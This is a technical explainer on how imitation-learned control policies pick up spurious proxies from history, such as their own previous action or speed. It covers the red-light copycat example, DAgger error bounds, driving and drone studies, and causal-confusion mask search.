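# Spurious proxies in policies that use history: what goes wrong when the Markov assumption fails

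## The Markov assumption, history and imitation

An agent that acts over time, such as a driving program or the controller of a robot arm, has to choose each action from what it has available at that moment. Most of the theory of such agents starts from the Markov assumption, which holds that some description of the present makes the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting what follows. A description with that property is a Markov state. Written out, the assumption is

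P(next state | present state, action, everything earlier) = P(next state | present state, action).

The positions of the pieces on a chessboard are almost a Markov state for the game, but they leave out some relevant history. For example, a king may castle only if it has not moved before, and the board does not show whether it has.

Robots and cars usually receive an observation, which is what the agent perceives at one moment and may leave out part of the state. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Distill or Decide?* that a single camera image shows where a robot's limbs are but not how fast they are moving. One object may also hide another. The obvious fix is to give the agent its history, the sequence of past observations and actions.

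Giving the agent access to history often makes it perform worse. Agents that learn from recorded histories tend to pick up a spurious proxy, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but stops doing so once the agent acts for itself. The agent's own previous action is a common example.

### Observations, policies and cloning

The standard formal model here is the partially observed Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward at each step, and a rule that turns states into observations. The states are still Markov in this model, but the agent's observations are not. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which several states can produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell them apart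 from a single observation.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. A policy with history typically takes in a short window of recent observations, a practice called frame-stacking. Early agents for Atari video games used the last four frames. The theory of state abstraction addresses the separate question of how much of the past a policy needs.

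Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from examples. Someone records a demonstrator doing the task, pairs each observation or window of observations with the action the demonstrator took next, and trains a network to predict that action. This is supervised learning, and the usual check is to measure how well the network predicts the actions in demonstrations kept out of training.

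The goal, however, is a good rollout rather than accurate prediction. In a rollout, the learned policy chooses its own actions, and those actions affect its later inputs. If a driving policy brakes later than the demonstrator did, its view of the road a second later will be different. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the observation that supervised learning assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and that a policy that influences its own future inputs breaks this assumption. The resulting difference between training inputs and rollout inputs is called covariate shift.

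### Tasks that need the past and tasks that merely include it

Some tasks require history. A driver needs to know the speed of the car ahead, which a single frame does not show. In other tasks, the agent lacks a fact that stays fixed for a whole episode, and it can infer that fact only from the results of earlier actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks of this type.

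Elsewhere the past is just there. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, took standard control benchmarks on which cloning already approached the demonstrator's performance, given enough demonstrations, and added the previous action to the input. The policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. (They call the underlying error causal misidentification.)

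*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings in which a person steers a robot hand to a drawer handle, stops for several steps, and then pulls. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the present cannot tell the first step of the pause from the last. It learns to move with some probability at each step and otherwise wait. History helps predict the person's actions here, whether or not opening the drawer requires it.

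The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix. An engineer can delete history that is available but not needed for the task, but if the task needs history, deleting it removes both the proxy and useful information, such as the speed of the car ahead.

### A car at a red light

Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that waits at a traffic light. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose a demonstration lasts 100 steps. The driver brakes for the 60 steps when the light is red and presses the throttle for the 40 when it is green. Every step except the first has a previous action, which leaves 99 predictions to make.

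A policy that repeats the previous action is right on 98 of 99 predictions and wrong only at the step where the light changes. A policy that looks at the light and is right 97% of the time scores about 96 of 99. The first policy therefore does better on held-out data, and training favours it too.

Then let each policy drive, starting with the brake on.

| | Repeats the last action | Reads the light |
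|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on the recording | 98 of 99 | about 96 of 99 |
| Correct actions in its own rollout | 60 of 100 | about 97 of 100 |
| Steps driven on green | 0 of 40 | about 39 of 40 |
| Steps driven on red | 0 of 60 | about 2 of 60 |

The repeating policy never moves. The light-reading policy also makes mistakes, lurching forward on red about twice, but its 97% accuracy on the held-out recording was a good guide to its accuracy on the road, which was also 97%. The score carried over because the light does not depend on what the car does. The previous action came from a driver who had looked at the light on the recording, but on the road it comes from the policy itself.

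A policy can learn to repeat the previous action even when that action is not in its input. Two consecutive frames are enough, because if the scene has not shifted, the car was braking. Wen and colleagues use the term copycat behaviour for predicting the next action by recovering and repeating the last one. They expect it wherever the demonstrator's actions correlate strongly over time and are easy to recover from the history. Faster sampling makes the correlation stronger. Recording the same scene at ten times the rate makes the repeating policy right on 998 of 999 predictions, but the car still does not move at the green light.

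A policy that read the light perfectly would score 99 of 99 and beat the copycat, so cloning can succeed here. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that cloning recovers the demonstrator's rule if the data are unlimited and cover every situation, and the network can represent the rule. Cloning learns the proxy instead when the real cue is hard to read, or when the data contain few moments at which cue and proxy disagree, as in the recording above, which has exactly one.

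### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell's analysis bounds the gap between prediction and control, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the bound in the form most later work cites, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate e, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Then the cloned policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²e.

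Until its first mistake, the policy faces the same situations the demonstrator would have faced, so the chance of any mistake in T steps is at most Te. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and from then on it can lose at most 1 per step, or T in all. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²e.

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. The loss over 100 steps can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing at this length for a policy that is 99% accurate on demonstrations. The actual loss can be below the bound and still be large. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which each output depends on the one before. Their formula for it gives about 29 expected mistakes at these values, whereas simply multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives one.

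Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let that policy run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

The procedure ends by keeping the policy that does best in validation. It is a form of on-policy training, since the learner trains on situations that its own actions produced. In the red-light example, a single round reverses the ranking. The copycat stays stopped through 40 steps of green, and the demonstrator labels each one "throttle". Over the combined 200 steps, repeating the last action is wrong 41 times, so its accuracy is just under 80%, while reading the light is still 97% accurate.

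The corresponding bound is uTe, where e is the policy's error rate on the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action adds at most one step's cost, u is 1, and for e = 0.01 and T = 100 the bound is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. If the mistake is irrecoverable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than cloning's.

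The e in uTe must be measured on the policy's own states, as the copycat shows. Each action that does not fit the light adds 1 to the loss. On the demonstrator's states the copycat errs once in 100 steps, so e is 0.01. On its own states it errs 40 times in 100, so e is 0.40. Using 0.40 in uTe gives 40, which is exactly the car's loss, while the held-out figure of 0.01 gives 1, which is too low by a factor of 40.

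Not all later restatements keep this distinction. Spencer and colleagues reproduce the T²e theorem with e as the error on the learner's own states. The inequality still holds, because u can never exceed T, but it no longer applies when only the policy's held-out accuracy is known, which is the case the original theorem addressed. Their own theorem on cloning uses error on demonstrations. It adds a quantity C, the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the demonstrator does, and bounds the extra cost by the smaller of TCue and T²e. In the red-light example, the demonstrations cover the critical situation, "green light, brake on", but very thinly. The demonstrator is in it for 1 step and the copycat for 40, so C is 40 and the bound is again 40.

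The comparison of 100 with 1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because it assumes the same e for both methods. DAgger's e is the error of the best available policy on all the states its learners visited, and those may be harder to label correctly than the states the demonstrator visited.

DAgger still did better than cloning in the experiments. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. With cloning, more laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In a Super Mario game, where the input included the last four images and the last six actions, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always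 jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data did not show how to get free.

### Where the worst case applies

The quadratic growth in error, T²e, is a worst case, and nothing close to it occurs on many benchmarks. Spencer and colleagues ran plain cloning on seven common control tasks, and its performance was within or near the demonstrator's margin of error on nearly all of them. They took this as a criticism of the benchmarks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth is partly a product of the training loss. The amount of data needed grows only linearly with T when cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, the demonstrator acts deterministically, and a single network serving all time steps can represent the demonstrator's rule. Under those conditions, methods like DAgger have no general advantage.

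Partial observation breaks the condition that the learner can represent the demonstrator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of a demonstrator who uses the whole history and a learner that sees only the present. They prove that in such mismatched cases, training with the standard loss can multiply the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the sequence length. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, add that this inflation can occur without any covariate shift, so feedback does not explain every failure of a mismatched learner.

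Song and colleagues trained simulated walking robots to imitate an expert that had access to the full state, while the robots saw only three stacked images. They varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps. The shortfall per step grew strongly with task length for cloned policies, and less strongly for policies trained with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that cloning errors probably compound more because of the mismatch between what the expert and the learner observe than because of a shortage of data. That seems the best reading of the two experiments, though it compares results across papers.

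Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be even worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length, even when the system is smooth and stable and both demonstrator and learner follow simple policies.

### The symptom

The sign of a spurious proxy is that adding history improves prediction on held-out demonstrations but worsens rollouts. Wen and colleagues describe this pattern in work going back years, in which policies that saw a single frame performed best at driving or control. In the Atari game Pong, de Haan and colleagues found that the policy with access to the previous action had a lower validation loss but also scored lower than the policy without it.

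Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with full histories still perform very poorly in robotics as of 2026. They suspect this is simply because longer inputs take far more data to learn from. If that were the only cause, held-out prediction should get worse too. Ordinary overfitting is therefore a poor explanation when held-out prediction improves while control gets worse.

A gap between prediction and control is, on its own, weak evidence that access to history causes a policy to fail. Lazzati and colleagues found that policies that predicted the demonstrator about equally well had very different success rates in several of their robot tasks, and they chose not to use validation error as a stand-in for success. A more informative comparison keeps the network and the demonstrations fixed and changes only the policy's access to history.

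That comparison is clearest when history is available but the task doesn't require it. When the task does require history, the policy without it lacks information it needs, so a policy with history can perform better and still rely on a proxy. A better reference for those tasks is a carefully trained DAgger policy with the same inputs, which Spencer and colleagues recommend as the upper reference for imitation in general. This takes more work, because someone has to run the learner and label what it does.

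## Driving policies that rely on the car's own past motion

A car's recent motion is usually a good guide to what its driver will do next, so copycat behaviour can easily arise in driving policies. In 2005, Urs Muller, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to steer an off-road robot around obstacles, in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, cite that work as earlier evidence that cloned policies overfit to the demonstrator's data. They also measured the effect of giving such a policy the car's past positions.

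One set of policies learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating the game's navigation system. Software detected the vehicles and pedestrians in each dashboard image and drew them on an overhead view. Each policy used both images to choose among nine combinations of steering and speed. In some versions, the overhead view also showed a trail of the car's past positions.

Each policy then drove ten times in each of eight places that were not in its training data. The game's AI took over whenever the car got stuck, and each takeover counted as an intervention. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the demonstrator's held-out actions, so lower is better.

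| Overhead view | Trail of past positions | Perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

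de Haan and colleagues reprinted the top pair as evidence that causal misidentification occurs in realistic driving. The bottom pair, which they left out, has the same pattern. That helps, because results varied a lot between runs: the collision rate with the trail was 6.49 plus or minus 5.72.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a road map instead of the trail. Perplexity barely changed, and the distance between interventions fell to 219 and 214. Adding an input therefore seems to worsen driving by itself, but the trail worsened it more, and only the trail improved prediction. Driving got worse even though the demonstrations included recoveries, which the team collected by disturbing the demonstrator's driving every 30 seconds and recording how it got back on course.

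### Hiding the trail in training

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used real cars at the self-driving company Waymo and about 60 days of continuous human driving data. Its network received overhead images, including a trail of the car's positions over the previous eight seconds, and predicted the car's path for the next two.

They give the example of a stop sign. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop has usually begun to slow down, and the trail shows it. A network can learn not to stop unless the trail already shows slowing. In a rollout, the car then never starts to slow and drives past the sign.

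One remedy, past-motion dropout, removes the car's past positions from half the training examples and leaves only its current position. In those examples, the network can predict a stop only from the stop sign or something else in the scene.

Even with this dropout, a network could learn to extrapolate when it has a trail and read the scene only when it doesn't, and the trail is always present in a rollout. Every version that Bansal and colleagues compared included the dropout, so their results do not show how much it helped. They also tested their final model in 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in, and it behaved correctly every time. This is good evidence that the model used the sign, but the dropout may not be the only reason. The team had also discarded recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, which are the examples most likely to teach a car to stay stopped.

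The version with dropout as its only addition handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes, but it hit a parked car in about half of the trials that required steering around one. It recovered in none of the 20 trials that started it off-centre on the approach to a curve. Training for the final model added artificially displaced paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and it skipped the imitation loss on a random half of the examples. The final model drove far better but predicted the human drivers' paths less accurately on 10,000 held-out examples.

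### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A policy can rely on a spurious proxy even without a record of the car's past motion, because its current speed can serve as one. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each policy received a single camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn right at the next junction". They included speed because without it the policy cannot determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach its target speed.

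In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later. Low speed therefore predicts no acceleration, and in a rollout a car that stops for any reason may never restart. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. The same loop occurs in the earlier red-light example, but with the previous action in place of speed.

They counted a failure as inertia when the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as they added training data. Their detailed breakdown does not separate inertia failures from other timeouts. In an empty town that the policies had not seen, under unfamiliar weather, the policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of episodes and timed out in 4%. The policy trained on 100 hours completed 55% and timed out in 42%. It also ran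 78% of the red lights there, compared with 64% for the 10-hour policy, so better compliance with traffic lights does not explain the stopping.

Codevilla and colleagues argue that more data can hurt because most driving consists of a few simple behaviours. Extra hours mainly repeat them, and the variety of the data grows too slowly to compensate. In the same empty town under familiar weather, however, timeouts fell from 13% to 8% with more data. Chance in training also matters a great deal. Two policies that differed only in their random seed failed in different ways, one mostly by colliding and the other more often by stopping for no reason. The rise in inertia failures also appears in averages over four training runs, so it is better supported than if it rested on a single pair of policies.

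Their remedy keeps the speed input but also trains the part of the network that processes the image to predict the car's current speed from the image alone. A single image contains no motion, so the network has to rely on things that make drivers go fast or slow, such as free space ahead, a bend or a red light. The image features then carry information that the policy would otherwise take from the speedometer.

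In the unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It made almost no difference in regular traffic (54% against 56%). Some cars still got stuck.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) takes the same idea further. It explicitly trains the first stage of the network to predict whether the car should stop or go, which nearly eliminated timeouts on the same benchmark. A few inertia failures remained, some at traffic lights. On an empty street, nothing moves while the car is stopped. According to the paper, a stuck car may escape more easily in traffic because the image changes when the vehicle ahead pulls away, and that can be enough to change the action.

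### High scores on recorded drives

Wang et al. and Codevilla et al. exposed the shortcut through closed-loop tests, in which the policy drives the car. Much of the field was using open-loop tests, in which the planner never moves the car. It predicts a path from a recorded moment, and the score depends on how close that path is to the human driver's.

The recorded speed in an open-loop test always comes from a competent human, so a planner that extrapolates from it is penalized very little. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Ego status means a car's readings of its own motion. An earlier planner, AD-MLP, had already matched the best systems with only the car's own motion and past path as input. Li and colleagues removed the past path, which left velocity,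 acceleration, turning and a driving command such as "turn left".

A planner without cameras missed the recorded positions by an average of 0.35 m over three seconds. VAD and UniAD, two full systems with cameras, missed by 0.37 m and 0.46 m when their planning modules also received ego status. Without ego status in any module, their errors rose to 1.25 m and 1.03 m. The camera-free planner did well partly because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

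They then altered VAD's inputs one at a time. Blank images destroyed its ability to detect objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 m. With the reading set to 100 metres per second, the predicted position after three seconds was 306 m from the recorded one, close to the 300 m a car would travel in that time at that speed.

Some of this sensitivity to speed is correct, because a car cannot change speed instantly and a planner given a higher speed should expect to travel further. The test with blank images is stronger evidence of a shortcut, although removing the images did have some effect. VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate at which its paths crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5% to 3.7%. Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure because the standard measures did not count these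 crossings, and their camera-free planner did worse on it than both full systems.

### What closed-loop tests found in 2025 and 2026

Later papers changed how planners are tested. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates real traffic in simulation and includes a wider range of driving than nuScenes. Of the five planners it compared, AD-MLP had the largest path error and also drove the worst. Open-loop scores can therefore be informative if the recordings contain enough moments when a driver does something new. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) made tampering with the speed reading a routine way to measure how much a planner depends on it.

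NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, filters out trivial scenes and scores a simulated four-second drive for safety and progress. A simple planner with only ego status scores 66.4, far below the 93.7 of DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner. But a planner can still score well without current camera images. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. Those features can show the road layout but not the current traffic. The modified planner scored 91.1.

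Löwens and colleagues looked at cases in which this planner stopped correctly at a crosswalk or a red light that it could not see. In most of them, the recorded motion at the start already showed braking. The planner could use the stored features to continue braking for the four seconds that the test lasted.

RealEngine, another of their benchmarks, runs the same scenes in open loop and closed loop, which separates the effect of the recorded motion from most other differences. In closed loop, the planner's speed reading reflects its own driving after the first planning step. The planner with stored features scored 87.1 in open loop, and the one with cameras scored 86.6. In closed loop, they scored 72.3 and 88.2 respectively. The comparison covers only 14 scenes, but the result is what one would expect from the shortcut.

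On Bench2Drive, every route begins with the car standing still, so the recorded motion provides no clues. The planner with stored features completed 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% for the camera-based planner. But closed-loop testing alone is not sufficient. On a third benchmark, whose routes were mostly straight, the two planners scored 32.2 and 36.4 respectively, and a version with neither cameras nor stored features still scored 29.1.

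While these results concern what scores well on a test, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects a policy's use of the same input in *DriveMLP*. They trained a small network by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The network drives the car and earns a reward at every step for being close to the human driver's position and speed. This is on-policy training, although no demonstrator labels the states the network reaches.

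One study compared planners with and without ego status on nuPlan, a benchmark made from over 1,500 hours of human driving. Adding ego status lowered the closed-loop score of a cloned transformer from 61.3 to 54.8, and that of a smaller cloned network only slightly, from 54.9 to 53.6. When the same small network was trained with reinforcement learning, adding ego status raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4. Speed is useful to a driver, and these results suggest that it hurt the cloned policies because of how they learned to use it. Reinforcement learning also differs from cloning in ways other than whose states it trains on, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

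### A drone that exchanged one proxy for another

If the car's own motion causes the problem, an obvious fix is to remove it from the input. In *AERO-VPA*, Lee (November 2026) tried this on a simulated drone that flies between waypoints in a forest. The controller receives images with depth, the direction of the goal, the drone's measured velocity and the last velocity command sent to the flight controller. Lee trained it by behaviour cloning on about 5.5 million frames from an expert planner. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 test missions.

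Lee tested which inputs the controller was using by replacing one at a time with its value from a different frame and measuring how much the output changed. Replacing the last command moved the output by 0.85 m/s, most of the way to the correct command for the other frame, since the correct commands for two frames typically differ by 1.13 m/s. Replacing the image or the goal moved it by only 0.01 m/s, so the controller was repeating its last command and practically ignoring the goal and the image of the forest.

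Lee then removed the last command from the controller's inputs and retrained it. Swapping the measured velocity now changed the output by 1.17 m/s, while swapping the image still changed it by only 0.03 m/s. The retrained controller also completed none of its 60 missions. The remaining attempts used DAgger, with the expert planner providing the demonstrations.

| Training | Input that the output mainly followed on expert frames | Median error on expert frames | Missions completed |
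|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all inputs | Last command | 0.02 m/s | 0 of 60 |
| Cloning, last command withheld | Measured velocity | 0.04 m/s | 0 of 60 |
| DAgger, one round, all inputs | Last command | Not given | 38 of 180 |
| DAgger, three rounds, last command withheld | Measured velocity | Not given | 20 of 180 |
| DAgger, three rounds, both withheld | Image and goal | 0.31 m/s | 24 of 180 |
| DAgger, three rounds, both hidden in half the frames | Last command | 0.04 m/s | 28 of 180 |

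Deleting an input removes a proxy only if no other input carries the same information. A drone's velocity follows its commands after a delay of about a quarter of a second and a further lag of half a second. In smooth expert flight, velocity and the last command are nearly interchangeable as inputs. Removing the last command raised the error on expert frames by only 0.02 m/s, so learning to look at the trees would still have barely reduced the training error.

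Withholding both inputs made the controller use the image and the goal, but its predictions became much worse. The right command depends partly on the drone's current speed, which the controller could no longer read directly. The last command also still affected the output through a separate part of the system, which forecasts the next scene. Swapping the command there changed the output by 0.33 m/s. Wen and colleagues' method for simulated walkers is meant to address this kind of redundancy by training the network's internal features to contain no information about the previous action.

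The method in the bottom row is close to ChauffeurNet's dropout, and its result suggests that the gap in that remedy is real. With both readings hidden in half the training frames, the controller still followed the last command whenever it was available. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences in completed missions mean little, and the swaps are clearer evidence.

A safety layer that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and corrects dangerous commands improved the drone's performance more than any change to its inputs. It increased the best controller's completed missions from 38 to 94 and helped all six DAgger versions by similar amounts, whichever input they followed. Some of the avoided crashes became timeouts, which rose from 2.8% to 23.3% of the best controller's missions.

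The result of the swap test depends on where the frames come from. The controller from the first DAgger round hardly reacted to a different image on expert frames, but on states from its own flights, a different image changed its output by a median of 0.17 m/s and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of cases. An engineer who deletes an input therefore needs to repeat the swaps on every remaining input, using frames from both the policy's own rollouts and the demonstrator's.

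## Benchmarks that show the learner its previous action

Deleting an input, as Lee did with the drone, helps only if the engineer knows which inputs carry the proxy. De Haan and colleagues proposed finding these inputs by experiment, and built a set of tests in which the proxy is known in advance. They also described the problem in terms of cause and effect, a description that Spencer and colleagues later disputed.

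### The brake light

de Haan and colleagues imagine two cloned driving policies. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both policies fit the recordings well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The other brakes only if the brake light is already on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause. This is causal misidentification.

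The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The previous state and action, together called Z, have arrows to every variable the agent observes now. Some of those variables, such as a pedestrian in the road, have an arrow to the demonstrator's next action. The others, such as the brake light, do not, and are called nuisance variables. The light still correlates with braking because Z affects both the light and the pedestrian's position.

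Suppose a recording has 100 frames and a pedestrian is in the road for 20 frames in a row. The driver brakes in exactly those 20, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road, driver brakes | 19 frames | 1 frame |
| Road clear, driver does not brake | 1 frame | 79 frames |

The driver brakes in 19 of the 20 frames with the light on, so P(brake | light on) is 0.95. Suppose an experimenter switches the light on by hand in every frame. The driver ignores it and still brakes in 20 of 100 frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.20. The "do" means that someone set the value from outside, rather than it occurring on its own.

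During a rollout, the policy's own actions switch the light on and off, much as the experimenter's intervention did. De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that a policy can withstand any shift in its inputs only if it models P(action | do(state)), which is what the demonstrator would do if someone set the state to a given value. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that models this correctly for every state must also have the correct causal graph, meaning it responds to the same variables as the demonstrator and ignores the rest.

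### Five tasks in two versions

The tests used five tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Each task came in two versions, only one of which showed the learner its previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, that version added the previous action to the input as an extra number, and the other put random noise in its place. In the Atari games, it printed a digit for the previous action in a corner of the screen, and the other left the screen unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

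All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, so the harm from the extra input appeared only in rollouts. In Pong, the digit even lowered the validation loss.

Showing the learner its previous action isolates the proxy well, but few real inputs show that action so plainly. Wen and colleagues made this criticism when they moved to tasks where the learner has to infer the action from its observations. For evidence outside the laboratory, de Haan and colleagues relied on driving policies that did worse when given the car's past positions.

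### Why recordings alone do not identify the causes

A standard statistical test counts a variable as a cause of the action if it still helps predict the action once Z is known. de Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Once Z was known, these figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the true causes and 0.027 for the nuisance variable. The test would reject all three variables, and the nuisance variable would come closest to passing.

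The test fails because MountainCar has no randomness in its physics. The previous state and action fully determine the car's present position and speed, so they add nothing to Z. In many real tasks, the previous state and action also fully determine part of the present state, such as a goal that stays the same throughout an episode.

### Training over masks, then searching them

De Haan and colleagues address the problem by training a policy for every possible set of causes and then finding out which one works.

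1. For each training example, draw a random mask, which is a list with a 0 or a 1 for every input variable.
2. Multiply the input by the mask, so that every variable with a 0 disappears.
3. Give the network the masked input and the mask itself, and train it to predict the demonstrator's action. The mask lets the network distinguish a deleted variable from one whose value happens to be zero.
4. Stop training, and search for the mask that gives the best policy.

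With n variables there are 2ⁿ masks, and a single network represents a policy for each one. Hopper has 14 variables, so it has 16,384 masks. The Pong experiment used 30 variables, which gives over a billion masks.

One way to search is to run the policy for an episode under some mask and record the total reward. A linear model then estimates how much each variable adds to the reward, and the search favours masks that keep the valuable ones. This makes it practical to search a billion masks, but the model cannot represent the effect of a variable that helps only in combination with another.

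The other way is to ask the demonstrator for the right action in the states where policies with different masks disagree most. The team finds these states by running a mixture of the policies. The search then favours masks whose policies predict the demonstrator's answers.

### Results against DAgger and other methods

Searching by reward worked better. On MountainCar and Hopper, after tens of episodes, the policies performed nearly as well as those that had never seen the previous action, and the chosen masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. In the Atari games, the policies found by the search matched the comparison policies in Pong and UpNDown, and the search improved the score in Enduro.

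Searching for a mask by asking the demonstrator questions closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, and it did not work on Atari. It still beat DAgger when both could ask the same small number of questions. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The mask search needs fewer answers because it only has to choose among policies already trained on the demonstrations, whereas DAgger uses the answers to train the whole policy.

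de Haan and colleagues also tested the network from step 3 with nothing masked, which amounts to ChauffeurNet's dropout. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than the search did, and in only one of the three Atari games. This fits the result of the similar test on Lee's drone.

Another comparison method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its rollouts from the demonstrations. On Hopper it needed about 1,500 episodes, but including the previous action in its input did not significantly change its performance. GAIL trains on the learner's own rollouts, where copying the last action soon produces behaviour unlike the demonstrator's. On Atari, GAIL never did better than chance.

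### What a mask cannot separate

The search assumes that each variable is either a cause or a nuisance. A pixel is neither, since it may show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. For the Atari games, the team first trained a separate network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe one thing. The compression alone lowered the scores somewhat.

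They checked how much this assumption matters by scrambling MountainCar's three variables, so that each input became a mixture of all three. No mask can remove the previous action from such a mixture without also removing part of the car's position and speed. MountainCar scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Scrambling lowered the score from −137 to −145 when the search used rewards, and from −140 to −165 when it used the demonstrator's answers.

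*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) rejects the need for separated variables, arguing that learning them is nearly impossible without built-in biases. But its method assumes that each input dimension always describes the same component of the scene, which is also a strong assumption for a camera image.

A more basic limit is that a mask either keeps a variable or drops it, so the method suits proxies that the policy can do without. In Codevilla and colleagues' driving policies, the car's speed was a shortcut, but the policy also needed it to choose between throttle and brake, so neither keeping nor dropping it would be right.

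Human gaze can help policies learn from images whose variables have not been separated. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) reused the Atari test, with past actions printed on the screen, and trained the network to attend to where human players looked. Its policies outscored plain cloning on the same screens by 571%. That percentage is hard to interpret because plain cloning does badly on these screens, and the low baseline inflates it. *GABRIL* (2025) also found that adding gaze improved an existing method that hides whole objects at random during training.

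### Is there a confounder at all?

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. A confounder here is a variable that makes P(action | state) differ from P(action | do(state)). They point out that the supposed confounder Z, the previous state and action, is fully observed in these benchmarks, and they found no true confounder.

The brake-light table illustrates this. If the policy sees both the pedestrian and the light, it can condition on both. The driver brakes when a pedestrian is in the road and doesn't brake when the road is clear, whether the light came on by itself or an experimenter switched it on. The gap between 0.95 and 0.20 appears only when we condition on the light alone.

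Cloning should then learn to ignore the light, given enough data and a network that can represent the driver's rule. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures come from too little data, a misspecified model (one that cannot represent the demonstrator's rule), or both. In the table, only 2 frames of 100 distinguish "brake for pedestrians" from "brake when the light is on". If a network has to make some errors, errors on those frames add little to its training loss. When the network drives, its own actions make those rare situations common.

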